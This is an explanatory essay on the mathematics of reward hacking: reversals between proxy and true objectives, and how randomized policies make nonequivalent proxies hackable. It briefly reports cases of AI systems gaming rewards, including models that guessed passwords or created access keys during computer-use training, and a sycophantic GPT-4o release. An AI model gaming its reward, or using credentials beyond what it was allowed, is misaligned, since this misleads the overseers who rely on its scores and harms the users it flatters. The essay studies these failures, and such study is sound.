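# How randomization lets an agent trade a true goal for a proxy, and whether forbidding it would help

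## What does it mean for a proxy objective to be safe to optimize?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent tries things out, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to do more of what earns high rewards. The rule that sets the rewards is called the reward function. Designers seldom have a reward function that covers everything they care about, so they train the agent on a proxy, which is something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want, such as points in a video game, approval from users, or automatic tests for code. The true goal is what the designers actually care about. In the theory, it is also a reward function, even if nobody could write it down.

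Reward hacking occurs when an agent does better by the proxy and worse by the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and ignored the track, and of universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize it.

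Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks in which the model operated software through a graphical screen. In a small fraction of these tasks, the model reached a login page without working credentials. The scoring turned out to favour runs in which it guessed common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic then tested for this behaviour in environments that had not had the flaw during training. Every production Claude model searched for credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious tampering in about a fifth of its runs. An audit found that around half of the company's computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an accessible opening for it, and the company withdrew them until it could improve them.

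A model can hack its reward without thinking about its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has only learned a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" hacks its reward without holding any such belief. The mathematical theory also describes only behaviour and scores, not motives.

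That theory starts with Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy, and began with the simpler question of when optimizing one could lead to worse behaviour at all. To answer that, they needed a precise account of what an agent can do and how an objective scores its behaviour.

### Policies, value and visit counts

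The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward t steps from now weight γ^t. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable.

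One of their examples is small enough to compute by hand. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. At each step it chooses its next state. The discount factor γ is one half.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a randomized policy picks actions with set probabilities. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use what happened earlier. The two-state example has infinitely many randomized policies but only four that are both deterministic and memoryless: always stay, always switch, always go to state 0, and always go to state 1.

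An agent can also randomize once, at the start, by drawing a whole policy at random and following it to the end, which is called a mixture. In a hallway, an agent following a half-and-half mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one end or the other, whereas an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders around the middle. An agent following a mixture has to remember which policy it drew, so a mixture is not always memoryless.

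Papers on this topic use "non-stationary" differently. Skalse and colleagues call memoryless policies "stationary" and history-dependent policies "non-stationary". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which generalizes their theory and corrects one of their theorems, uses "non-stationary" for the narrower class of policies whose probabilities vary with the time step.

The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the discounted total reward it earns on average over all the ways events could go:

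J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Value has a second form, and most of the theory rests on it. Let F(s,a) be the visit count of action a in state s: the number of times the policy takes that action there, in expectation and with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can group together all the steps at which the agent did a in s. Each of them pays R(s,a), so

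J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a),

where the sum runs over every state and action. Value is a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as weights.

In the two-state example, one policy switches states at every step. If it starts in state 0, it is there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It is in state 1 at the other steps, for a count of 2/3. If it starts in state 1, the counts swap. Both starts are equally likely, so each state has an average count of 1. Suppose the reward is 3 for leaving state 0, 2 for leaving state 1, 1 for remaining in state 1 and 0 for remaining in state 0. Then the switching policy is worth 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The policy that always stays put has a count of 1 for remaining in each state, so it is worth 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. The policy that always heads for state 1 has a count of 1.5 for remaining there and 0.5 for leaving state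 0, so it is worth 1 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.

Visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, not on the rewards. When designers replace the true goal with a proxy, each policy keeps the same counts and only the weights change. Comparing a proxy with the true goal therefore means comparing two sets of weights on the same counts.

All of this assumes that the designers judge policies by their value, which is an average, and prefer higher values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states this as the field's standard assumption.

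### Reversals

Each policy now has two scores, its value under the proxy and its value under the true goal. Together they make up its value pair, which one can draw as a point in the plane. A reversal is a pair of policies, π and π′, that the two objectives rank in strictly opposite order:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true goal hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains at least one reversal, and unhackable if it contains none. Both inequalities in a reversal must be strict, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same value when one is truly better, or different values when the two are equally good by the true goal. It may never give the truly worse policy a higher value than the better one.

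A proxy and a true goal are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if they are equivalent or if either is trivial. Two objectives are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank the whole set in the same order, ties included. For instance, doubling every reward produces an equivalent objective. An objective is trivial on a set if every policy in the set has the same value. A trivial objective never puts one policy strictly ahead of another, so it can't reverse another objective's ranking. A trivial proxy is therefore safe but useless, because it gives training nothing to improve. The remaining question is whether a nontrivial proxy can make fewer distinctions than the true goal, or slightly different ones, without ever ranking two policies in the opposite order.

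### A robot with eight behaviours

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It decides once which rooms to clean, and each room it cleans earns a fixed, non-negative reward. If the robot can't randomize, it has eight possible behaviours. An objective lists the three rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen, and a behaviour's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. The table shows the value of all eight behaviours under five objectives.

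| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

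Suppose first that the owner cares about all rooms equally, so the true goal is (1, 1, 1), but the proxy (1, 1, 0) leaves out the kitchen. A reversal would be a pair of behaviours in which the one with the higher proxy value has the lower true value. Doing nothing and cleaning only the kitchen both have proxy value 0, with true values of 0 and 1. Behaviours with proxy value 1 have true values of 1 or 2, and those with proxy value 2 have true values of 2 or 3. The lowest true value at each proxy level equals the highest at the level below, so there is no reversal.

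This pair is also neither equivalent nor trivial. The proxy assigns a higher value to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the kitchen, although the two are tied under the true goal. It also assigns the same value to doing nothing as to cleaning the kitchen, although these differ under the true goal. So a proxy can leave something out and still be safe, at least for a robot restricted to these eight behaviours. If the robot may also choose among them at random, the same proxy produces reversals.

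The absence of reversals makes a proxy safe only in the sense that a strict gain in the proxy never comes with a loss in the true goal. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom already has the highest possible proxy value, 2, so the proxy gives it no incentive to clean the kitchen too. A robot that used to clean all three rooms could stop cleaning the kitchen with no change in its proxy value, even though the owner would be worse off.

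The proxy (1, 0, 0) counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic has proxy value 1 and true value 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has proxy value 0 and true value 2. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of behaviours. It occurs because the omitted bedroom and kitchen are together worth more to the owner than the attic, so a robot that cleans the attic instead of them gains proxy value but loses true value. Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing the proxy includes. With (1, 1, 0), the omitted kitchen matters exactly as much as the attic, which is the borderline case. If the kitchen had been worth 1.1, cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the kitchen alone would have formed a reversal under that proxy.

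A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences in how much the rooms are worth. If the proxy is (1, 1, 1), which counts cleaned rooms, and the true goal is (1, 1.5, 2), there is again no reversal. Cleaning any two rooms is truly worth at least 2.5, cleaning one is worth at most 2, and cleaning all three is worth the most. But if the kitchen's true worth rises from 2 to 3, the proxy still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms together are worth only 2.5. This reversal appears once the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined. The proxy doesn't show where that threshold is, so a designer would have to know the true goal rather well to know that counting rooms was good enough.

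For any number of rooms, the proxy is hackable exactly when the two objectives rank some pair of room sets in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for omitting or smoothing over details that would let a designer skip this comparison. With ten rooms, there are 1,024 possible behaviours, one for each set of rooms, and more than half a million pairs to compare.

### Symmetry, chains and the choice of policies

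The definition treats the proxy and the true goal symmetrically, so every reversal is still a reversal if the two are swapped. Designers worry about agents that score well and behave badly, and much less about agents that behave very well and score low. Every reversal includes the worrying case, because moving from the policy with the lower proxy value to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true goal. The definition does not consider whether training would ever reach that first policy, which does better on the true goal but worse on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an agent is most unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they suggest that later work should weigh reversals by how probable they are.

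Unhackability is also not transitive. Even if a first objective has no reversal with a second, and the second has none with a third, the first and third may still have one. Skalse and colleagues point to the trivial objective, which is unhackable with every other objective, so transitivity would make every pair of objectives unhackable. The cleaning robot is a less artificial example. There is no reversal between (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the table shows none between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), but there is one between (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). A designer who simplifies an objective one room at a time, and checks each version only against the previous one, can therefore end up with a hackable proxy even if every check passes.

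Whether a proxy is safe to optimize also depends on which policies are under consideration. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable over all eight behaviours, but its only reversal involves cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, that behaviour is impossible and the reversal disappears. Removing policies can eliminate reversals but never create them, and the opposite holds for adding policies.

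A set of only two policies may be enough for some purposes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition, which it calls canonical and "particularly strict", to a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a repaired proxy. The optimal policy's proxy value is at least as high as the reference policy's, and the paper proves that its true value is too, so the set contains no reversal. This guarantees that replacing the reference policy with the optimal one does not lower the true value, but the guarantee does not cover policies that training might produce along the way.

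The central theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that if two objectives have no reversal on the set of all memoryless policies, and neither is trivial there, then they are equivalent. An unhackable proxy can therefore be perfectly informative, provided that it ranks all policies just as the true goal does. The theorem rules out the middle ground between trivial and equivalent, which (1, 1, 0) occupies when the robot is deterministic. The paper's abstract misstates this result, saying that over all randomized policies, "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". Read literally, this would make even a proxy identical to the true goal hackable, which is absurd.

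A reward function can also be trivial without being constant. In the two-state example, let the reward be −0.5 for staying in state 0, −1 for leaving it, 0.5 for leaving state 1 and 0 for staying there. Each of the four deterministic policies then has a value of −0.5, and so does every randomized one, because whatever the agent gains by entering a state is cancelled on its next step. Adding these rewards to any objective shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so two reward functions can look quite different and still be equivalent.

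### Why every pair of policies counts

A less demanding definition would consider only the policy with the highest proxy value, and ask how good it is by the true goal. This would be enough if training finds that policy. Counting rooms would then be a fine proxy for the true goal (1, 1.5, 3), because cleaning all three rooms is best under both.

Skalse and colleagues reject this because training often settles on policies well short of the optimum. By "optimizing" they mean a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy values, with no assumption about the route it takes or where it stops. Agents can also improve suddenly by changing their behavior. One simulated running robot began cartwheeling and outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. In other experiments the proxy and the true goal rose together for a while, until the true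 goal collapsed and the proxy kept rising. Suppose a cleaning robot at an intermediate stage of training switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Its proxy value rises from 1 to 2, but its true value falls from 3 to 2.5. An owner who receives the robot at that stage is worse off, even though cleaning the whole house would have been best of all.

Deployed systems are also only partly optimized. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new version. It also flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause this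 and that the user feedback probably made it worse. Presumably neither version was the best possible policy for pleasing users, but the proxy still misled, because the trials favoured the new version and the company, on reflection, preferred the old one.

Because the definition covers every pair, one reversal among half a million makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to stumble on it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and mention a looser version that would count a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some margin. Under their strict definition, unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, while hackability means only that it could.

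## How does randomizing between behaviours create a trade between proxy and true goal?

With the proxy (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the kitchen, and the true goal (1, 1, 1), the cleaning robot's eight deterministic behaviours contain no reversal, so the proxy is safe if the robot can choose only among those. Suppose the robot can also toss a fair coin before it starts, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The value of the coin toss is the average over the two outcomes, which is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 under both objectives. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true goal. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the robot's proxy value from 0 to 0.5 and lowers its true value from 1 to 0.5, which makes the proxy hackable.

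The coin need not be fair. If the robot cleans the attic with probability p and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is p under both objectives. Compared with cleaning the kitchen, this behaviour gives a reversal for every p strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the two behaviours tie on the proxy, and at p = 1 they tie on the true goal. A deterministic robot can only choose p = 0 or p = 1, and neither produces a reversal.

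The proxy that counts rooms, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, was also safe for the deterministic robot, but it fails in the same way when the robot can randomize. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.4, and otherwise doing nothing, is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under the proxy and 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 under the true goal. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true goal, so the gamble scores higher on the proxy even though it is truly worse.

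### Agreement on order is not enough

In both robot examples the proxy blurs some distinction that the owner cares about. Gambles can also produce a reversal when the proxy ranks every behaviour exactly as the true goal does. Suppose an agent has three behaviours with these values:

| Behaviour | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both objectives rank A first, B second and C last, so they are equivalent on these three behaviours. Suppose the agent follows A with probability p and C otherwise. This mixture is worth 10p under both objectives. It is better than B on the proxy if p is above 0.5, and worse than B on the true goal if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.55, for example, the mixture is worth 5.5 under both, so an agent that switches from B to the mixture gains 0.5 on the proxy and loses 0.5 on the true goal.

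The break-even probability of B is the chance of getting A, against C, at which the gamble is exactly as good as B. For any objective J it is

q(B) = (J(B) − J(C)) / (J(A) − J(C)).

In this example, the break-even probability is 0.5 under the proxy and 0.6 under the true goal, and every probability strictly between the two gives a reversal. The order of the three behaviours puts almost no limit on the break-even probability. If B's true value were 9.9, the order would stay the same, but the true break-even probability would be 0.99, so the harmful gambles would range from 0.5 to 0.99. This range disappears only if B's true value is 5.

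Break-even probabilities depend on how far apart the values are. By the proxy, A is ahead of B by 5 and B is ahead of C by 5. By the true goal, the gaps are 4 and 6. An agent doesn't need to compare the gaps to choose A, B or C for certain, but it does to decide whether to give up B for a gamble between A and C. The possible gain from that gamble is larger by the proxy than by the true goal, and the possible loss is smaller, so an agent using the proxy will judge some bad gambles to be good.

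Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which asks what a goal must be like for a reward function to express it, show that a ranking of gambles can express such sizes without using any numbers for value. Suppose that A is better than B by k times as much as B is better than C. In terms of value, J(A) − J(B) = k(J(B) − J(C)), and solving for J(B) gives

J(B) = (1/(1+k)) J(A) + (k/(1+k)) J(C).

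The right-hand side is the value of a gamble that gives A with probability 1/(1+k) and C otherwise. Specifying the ratio of the two gaps is therefore equivalent to specifying the gamble that is exactly as good as B. The break-even probability of A is 1/2 under the proxy, where k is 1, and 0.6 under the true goal, where k is 4/6.

Rounding off a true goal also changes the gaps between rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe an agent that can move left, move right or stay still, and whose true reward follows a bell curve over its position. The proxy is a step function that gives a fixed reward near the peak and nothing farther out. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent stands 1.5 standard deviations from the peak, just inside the step, and can move to the peak on one side or to a position 3 standard deviations from the peak on the other. The true rewards are then about 1 at the peak, 0.32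 where the agent stands and 0.01 at the outer position, while the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The proxy never ranks a worse position above a better one. But an even gamble between the peak and the outer position has a true reward of about 0.51, which is better than the 0.32 for staying still, and a proxy reward of 0.5, which is worse than 1. The designers would want the gamble here, so the agent hacks the proxy by staying where it is.

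### Mixing makes the set of value pairs convex

Take any two policies, π and π′, and let the agent draw π with probability λ and π′ with probability 1 − λ. To find the value of this mixture, average first over the draw and then over everything that follows it:

J(mixture) = λ J(π) + (1 − λ) J(π′).

The formula holds for the proxy and the true goal with the same λ, so the mixture's value pair lies on the line segment between the value pairs of π and π′. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value pair covers the whole segment. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. So if an agent can follow every mixture of its policies, its value pairs form a convex set.

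For such an agent, Skalse and colleagues take one that can use any history-dependent policy. A mixture appears to need something more, namely a private note of which policy the agent drew. In fact the agent can do without the note, because its own past actions contain the relevant information. In the hallway, an agent can imitate the half-and-half mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" by choosing its first direction at random and then repeating whatever it did before. In general, let h be the history so far, and let L(h) and L′(h) be the probabilities with which π and π′ would have chosen the past actions in it. The agent then takes action a with probability

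[ λ L(h) π(a|h) + (1 − λ) L′(h) π′(a|h) ] / [ λ L(h) + (1 − λ) L′(h) ].

This weights each policy by the probability that the agent drew it, given what the agent has done since. The result is a single history-dependent policy that behaves just like the mixture.

Researchers who study decision problems with several objectives use the same geometry, giving each policy one score per objective. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) discuss a small example with two kinds of cost, in which the agent's first move, left or right, determines everything that follows. If γ is one half, going left costs (1, 0) in total and going right costs (0, 1), and no deterministic policy has any other cost. An agent that picks a side at random has an expected cost of (0.5, 0.5). This compromise can suit someone who cares about both costs, and Feinstein and colleagues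 allow randomized policies throughout their paper so as not to miss such options. Randomizing adds the same kind of intermediate point when the two scores are a proxy and a true goal, but then the agent chooses its policy by only one of the scores.

In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove that the attainable scores form a closed convex polytope in which each corner is the score of a deterministic policy. Their result covers finite, discounted problems in which the process may start in any state. With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon or, in special cases, a line segment or a single point.

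The two-state example provides such a polygon. Let the proxy be the reward function under which always switching was worth 5, and let the true goal differ from it only in that remaining in state 1 is worth 1.4 instead of 1. The visit counts then give these value pairs:

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| always go to state 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always stay | 1 | 1.4 |
| always go to state 1 | 3 | 3.6 |
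| always switch | 5 | 5 |

The proxy and the true goal don't rank any two of the four policies in opposite orders. But an agent that randomizes can also reach every point inside the quadrilateral that has those policies as its corners. If it picks "always switch" with probability 0.575 and "always go to state 0" otherwise, its value is 3.3 under both objectives. "Always go to state 1" has a lower value on the proxy (3) and a higher one on the true goal (3.6). The two reward functions differ in only one of their four entries, and by only 0.4.

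### Without reversals, every value pair lies on one line

Each policy's pair of values can be plotted as a point, with proxy value on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis. Two policies form a reversal exactly when one point lies to the right of the other and below it. The general result follows from finding which convex sets contain no such pair of points.

If the set contains three points that do not lie on one line, it contains the whole triangle between them, because it is convex. Any point inside the triangle has a small disc around it that also lies in the triangle, so we can take a short step to the right and down without leaving the set. The start and end points of that step form a reversal. The points of a convex set without reversals must therefore all lie on a single line.

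The line can't slope downwards, since any two points on a falling line form a reversal. That leaves three possibilities, apart from the case of a single point, where both objectives are trivial:

- On a rising line, J_true = a · J_proxy + b for some positive a. A higher proxy value always comes with a higher true value, so the objectives are equivalent.
- On a horizontal line, every policy has the same true value, so the true goal is trivial.
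- On a vertical line, every policy has the same proxy value, so the proxy is trivial.

This proves that if an agent can follow every mixture of its policies, a proxy and a true goal with no reversals between them must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial. The proof relies on both values being averages and makes no assumption about the number of states or policies.

The disc in this argument corresponds to small changes in the odds. In the example with A, B and C, a mixture with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% has the value pair (5, 5.4). If the agent changes the probabilities to 41%, 20% and 39%, the pair becomes (5.1, 5.3). The agent has moved probability away from B, which the proxy undervalues, and divided it between A and C so that the proxy value rises slightly. Any mixture that gives all three behaviours a positive probability allows an adjustment like this.

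The converse also holds. If an agent's original behaviours all lie on a rising, horizontal or vertical line, so do their mixtures, and no reversal can appear. A designer who knew both objectives could therefore check only the original behaviours. For the cleaning robot, doing nothing is worth 0 under every objective, so a rising line must pass through the origin. A nontrivial proxy is then unhackable only if it multiplies the true worth of every room by the same positive number. An owner who cares equally about all three rooms can use (2, 2, 2), but (1, 1, 0.99) already has reversals. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.995 is worth 0.995 under both objectives, while cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 0.99 under that proxy and 1 under the true goal. Choosing the attic option because it scores higher on the proxy loses only 0.005 of true worth, but this still counts as a reversal.

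The proof doesn't depend on why the two values differ, so it also applies to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and compares a policy's value under the real environment's transition function with its value under the model's. Both values are still averages over the draw, so both change linearly with the mixing probability. The paper concludes that if neither transition function is trivial and the two are not equivalent, some pair of policies has opposite rankings under the model and in reality. It states this for policies that depend on the current state and the time step. But an agent following such a policy doesn't look at its past actions, so in general it can't act as a mixture would under both transition functions at once. The argument as given fits agents that can use their whole history.

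### The proof from shared best and worst policies

Skalse and colleagues prove the result for history-dependent policies differently, by comparing every policy with gambles between the best and worst policies. They assume that there is no reversal between the proxy and the true goal and that neither is trivial, and aim to show that the two must be equivalent.

The proof starts from a policy π* that is best under both objectives and a policy π⊥ that is worst under both. Skalse and colleagues assume that these policies exist, but this needs an argument, since two objectives often have different best policies. We can find π* by adding the two reward functions, which gives each policy the value J_proxy + J_true. Feinstein and colleagues note that a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy for any single reward function, so let π* be optimal for the combined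 one. Suppose that some other policy π had a higher proxy value than π*. Since there are no reversals, π would have at least as high a true value, and so a higher sum. This contradicts the optimality of π* for the combined reward, so π* is best under the proxy. The same argument with the objectives exchanged shows that π* is best under the true goal. Repeating the argument with the sign of the combined reward changed gives π⊥.

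Adding the two objectives together matters when several policies tie for best under one of them. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), cleaning only the attic and bedroom scores the same as cleaning all three rooms, though the owner prefers all three. Maximizing the proxy alone could therefore produce either policy. The combined reward is 4 for cleaning two rooms and 5 for cleaning all three, so maximizing it selects the policy that is best under both objectives.

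Next, let π_λ be the mixture that follows π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. Because neither objective is trivial, the proxy value and the true value of π_λ both increase linearly from their lowest possible values to their highest as λ rises from 0 to 1. So for any policy π, exactly one probability α gives π_α the same proxy value as π, and exactly one probability β gives π_β the same true value as π. These are the break-even probabilities of π under the two objectives, with π* and π⊥ in the roles of A and C.

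Suppose that α and β differ, and let δ = (α + β)/2 be the midpoint between them. If α is smaller than β, then δ is above α, so π_δ has a higher proxy value than π. It is also below β, so π_δ has a lower true value than π. This is a reversal. If α is larger than β, both inequalities flip, which is also a reversal. We assumed that no reversals exist, so α and β must be equal for every policy.

Each policy then has one break-even probability, which is the same under both objectives. A policy's proxy value and true value both rise with this probability, so the two objectives rank all policies in the same order. Each policy is also the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both objectives. For example, a policy that is 30% of the way under the proxy is also 30% of the way under the true goal. All the pairs of proxy and true values therefore lie on a rising line, as in the convexity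 argument.

Besides proving the theorem, the midpoint serves as a recipe for finding reversals whenever two objectives share a best and a worst policy. For the robot with proxy (1, 1, 0), the shared best behaviour is to clean all three rooms, with value pair (2, 3), and the shared worst is to do nothing. The other six behaviours have these break-even probabilities:

| Rooms cleaned | Under the proxy (α) | Under the true goal (β) |
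|---|---|---|
| only the attic, or only the bedroom | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| only the kitchen | 0 | 1/3 |
| attic and bedroom | 1 | 2/3 |
| kitchen and one other room | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The two break-even probabilities differ in every row, so each of these behaviours forms a reversal with some gamble between cleaning the whole house and cleaning nothing. For the kitchen, the midpoint between the two probabilities is 1/6. Cleaning the whole house with that probability is worth 1/3 under the proxy and 1/2 under the true goal, while reliably cleaning the kitchen is worth 0 and 1, so the gamble scores better on the proxy but serves the owner worse. For the attic, the midpoint is 5/12. Cleaning the whole house with that probability is worth about 0.83 under the proxy and 1.25 under the true goal, while reliably cleaning the attic is worth 1 under both, so here the reliable behaviour scores better on the proxy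 but serves the owner worse. An agent can therefore hack the proxy by switching from a behaviour to a gamble when the proxy's break-even probability for that behaviour is lower than the true goal's, or from a gamble to the behaviour when it is higher.

If two objectives have no shared best policy, the midpoint recipe does not apply, but it isn't needed either, because the policies already contain a reversal. The argument that found π* assumed only that there were no reversals, so if no such π* exists, that assumption must be false.

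### The comparison with utility theory

Economists and philosophers studied the difference between the order and the strength of preferences long before reinforcement learning. Choices between guaranteed outcomes show which outcomes people prefer but not by how much. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, credits Frank Ramsey with pointing out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utility function than how it ranks outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

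Their theorem starts from a ranking of gambles and constructs numerical utilities from it. In Bowling and colleagues' version, the ranking must satisfy four axioms. It must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it must remain so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. And for any outcome ranked between two others, there must be a probability at which a gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose average orders the gambles in the same way. This function is unique up to scale and origin, so if u is one such function, the others are a·u + b with a positive.

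Temperature scales have the same freedom. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Break-even probabilities are ratios of differences in utility, so they too stay the same when the scale and origin change. One can build a utility function from them by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0, the best 1, and every other outcome its break-even probability.

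In the proof by Skalse and colleagues, α and β are the utilities of a policy on that scale, with α computed from the proxy and β from the true goal. The theorem on reversals is closely related to the uniqueness of utility, but it assumes less. Uniqueness concerns two utility functions that rank all gambles identically, including ties. In that case, π and π_α are equally good under the proxy, so they must also be equally good under the true goal, which makes α and β equal. The absence of reversals is a weaker condition, because two policies may tie under one objective while one is strictly better under the other. A mismatch between α and β is compatible with this condition until the midpoint turns it into a strict disagreement. Unless one objective is trivial, the weaker condition therefore also implies that the proxy's values can differ from the true values only in scale and origin.

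This applies to the values of policies, and the rewards that produce those values can differ much more. Bowling and colleagues obtain a reward function that is unique up to scale by adding a fifth axiom, about how an earlier step affects preferences over what follows. But their ranking covers gambles over all finite histories, including ones that a particular environment would never produce. A designer who compares policies in one fixed environment has fewer comparisons from which to determine the reward. In the two-state example, adding the trivial rewards under which every policy is worth −0.5 to the true goal gives a proxy that differs from it in three of four entries and still has no reversals. The earlier proxy, which differs in a single entry by 0.4, does have reversals.

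## What does continuity of value contribute, and what happens without it?

The proof from shared best and worst policies assumes that every policy has a break-even probability, an assumption utility theorists call the continuity axiom. In this field, continuity can also mean that a policy's value changes smoothly as the agent adjusts its action probabilities. The two kinds of continuity play different roles in the theory, and neither is enough to produce reversals.

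### Smooth values and break-even gambles

Smoothness is a mathematical fact about problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. In the two-state example, take the rewards under which always switching is worth 5. Suppose that the agent leaves state 0 with probability x whenever it is there, and leaves state 1 with probability y. Its value is then

J = 1 + 4x(1 + 2y) / (1 + x + y).

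Setting x and y to 1 gives 5, the value of always switching, and setting both to 0 gives 1, the value of always staying. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a policy's value is always a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The denominator is never zero, so the value has no jumps or corners.

Value does curve as the action probabilities change, however. If y stays at 0 while x rises from 0 to 1, the policy changes gradually from "always stay", worth 1, to "always go to state 1", worth 3. At x = ½ the value is about 2.33, whereas a half-and-half mixture of the two policies is worth exactly 2. The mixing proof varies only the probability of drawing a whole policy, and value is linear in that probability. Smoothness in the action probabilities matters for agents that decide afresh at every step and so can't follow such a mixture.

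*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives computer-checked proofs of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, explains the continuity axiom as ruling out sudden jumps in preference. As the chance of the best outcome rises, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes can't go from worse than a middle outcome to better than it without being equally good at some point.

When value is an expected total reward, the continuity axiom holds automatically, because changing a gamble's odds moves its value through every point between the values of its two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues write both the proxy and the true goal as reward functions, so they don't need to assume continuity separately. Continuity also matters for the convexity argument, which requires each policy's value under each objective to be a single number.

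### Continuity without averaging

Continuity alone does not lead to reversals. Suppose an agent's only decision is where to set a dial, and a setting of x scores ReLU(x) on the proxy and tanh(x) on the true goal. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while tanh(x) rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Both scores are continuous, and turning the dial up never lowers either one, so there are no reversals. Neither score is constant, and the two are not equivalent, because negative settings all score the same on the proxy but differently on the true goal.

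This changes if the agent can choose the setting at random and the designers average the scores. Setting the dial to 2 with probability 0.55, and to 0 otherwise, scores 1.1 on the proxy and about 0.53 on the true goal. Always setting it to 1 scores 1 on the proxy and about 0.76 on the true goal. This is a reversal, because the random choice scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true goal.

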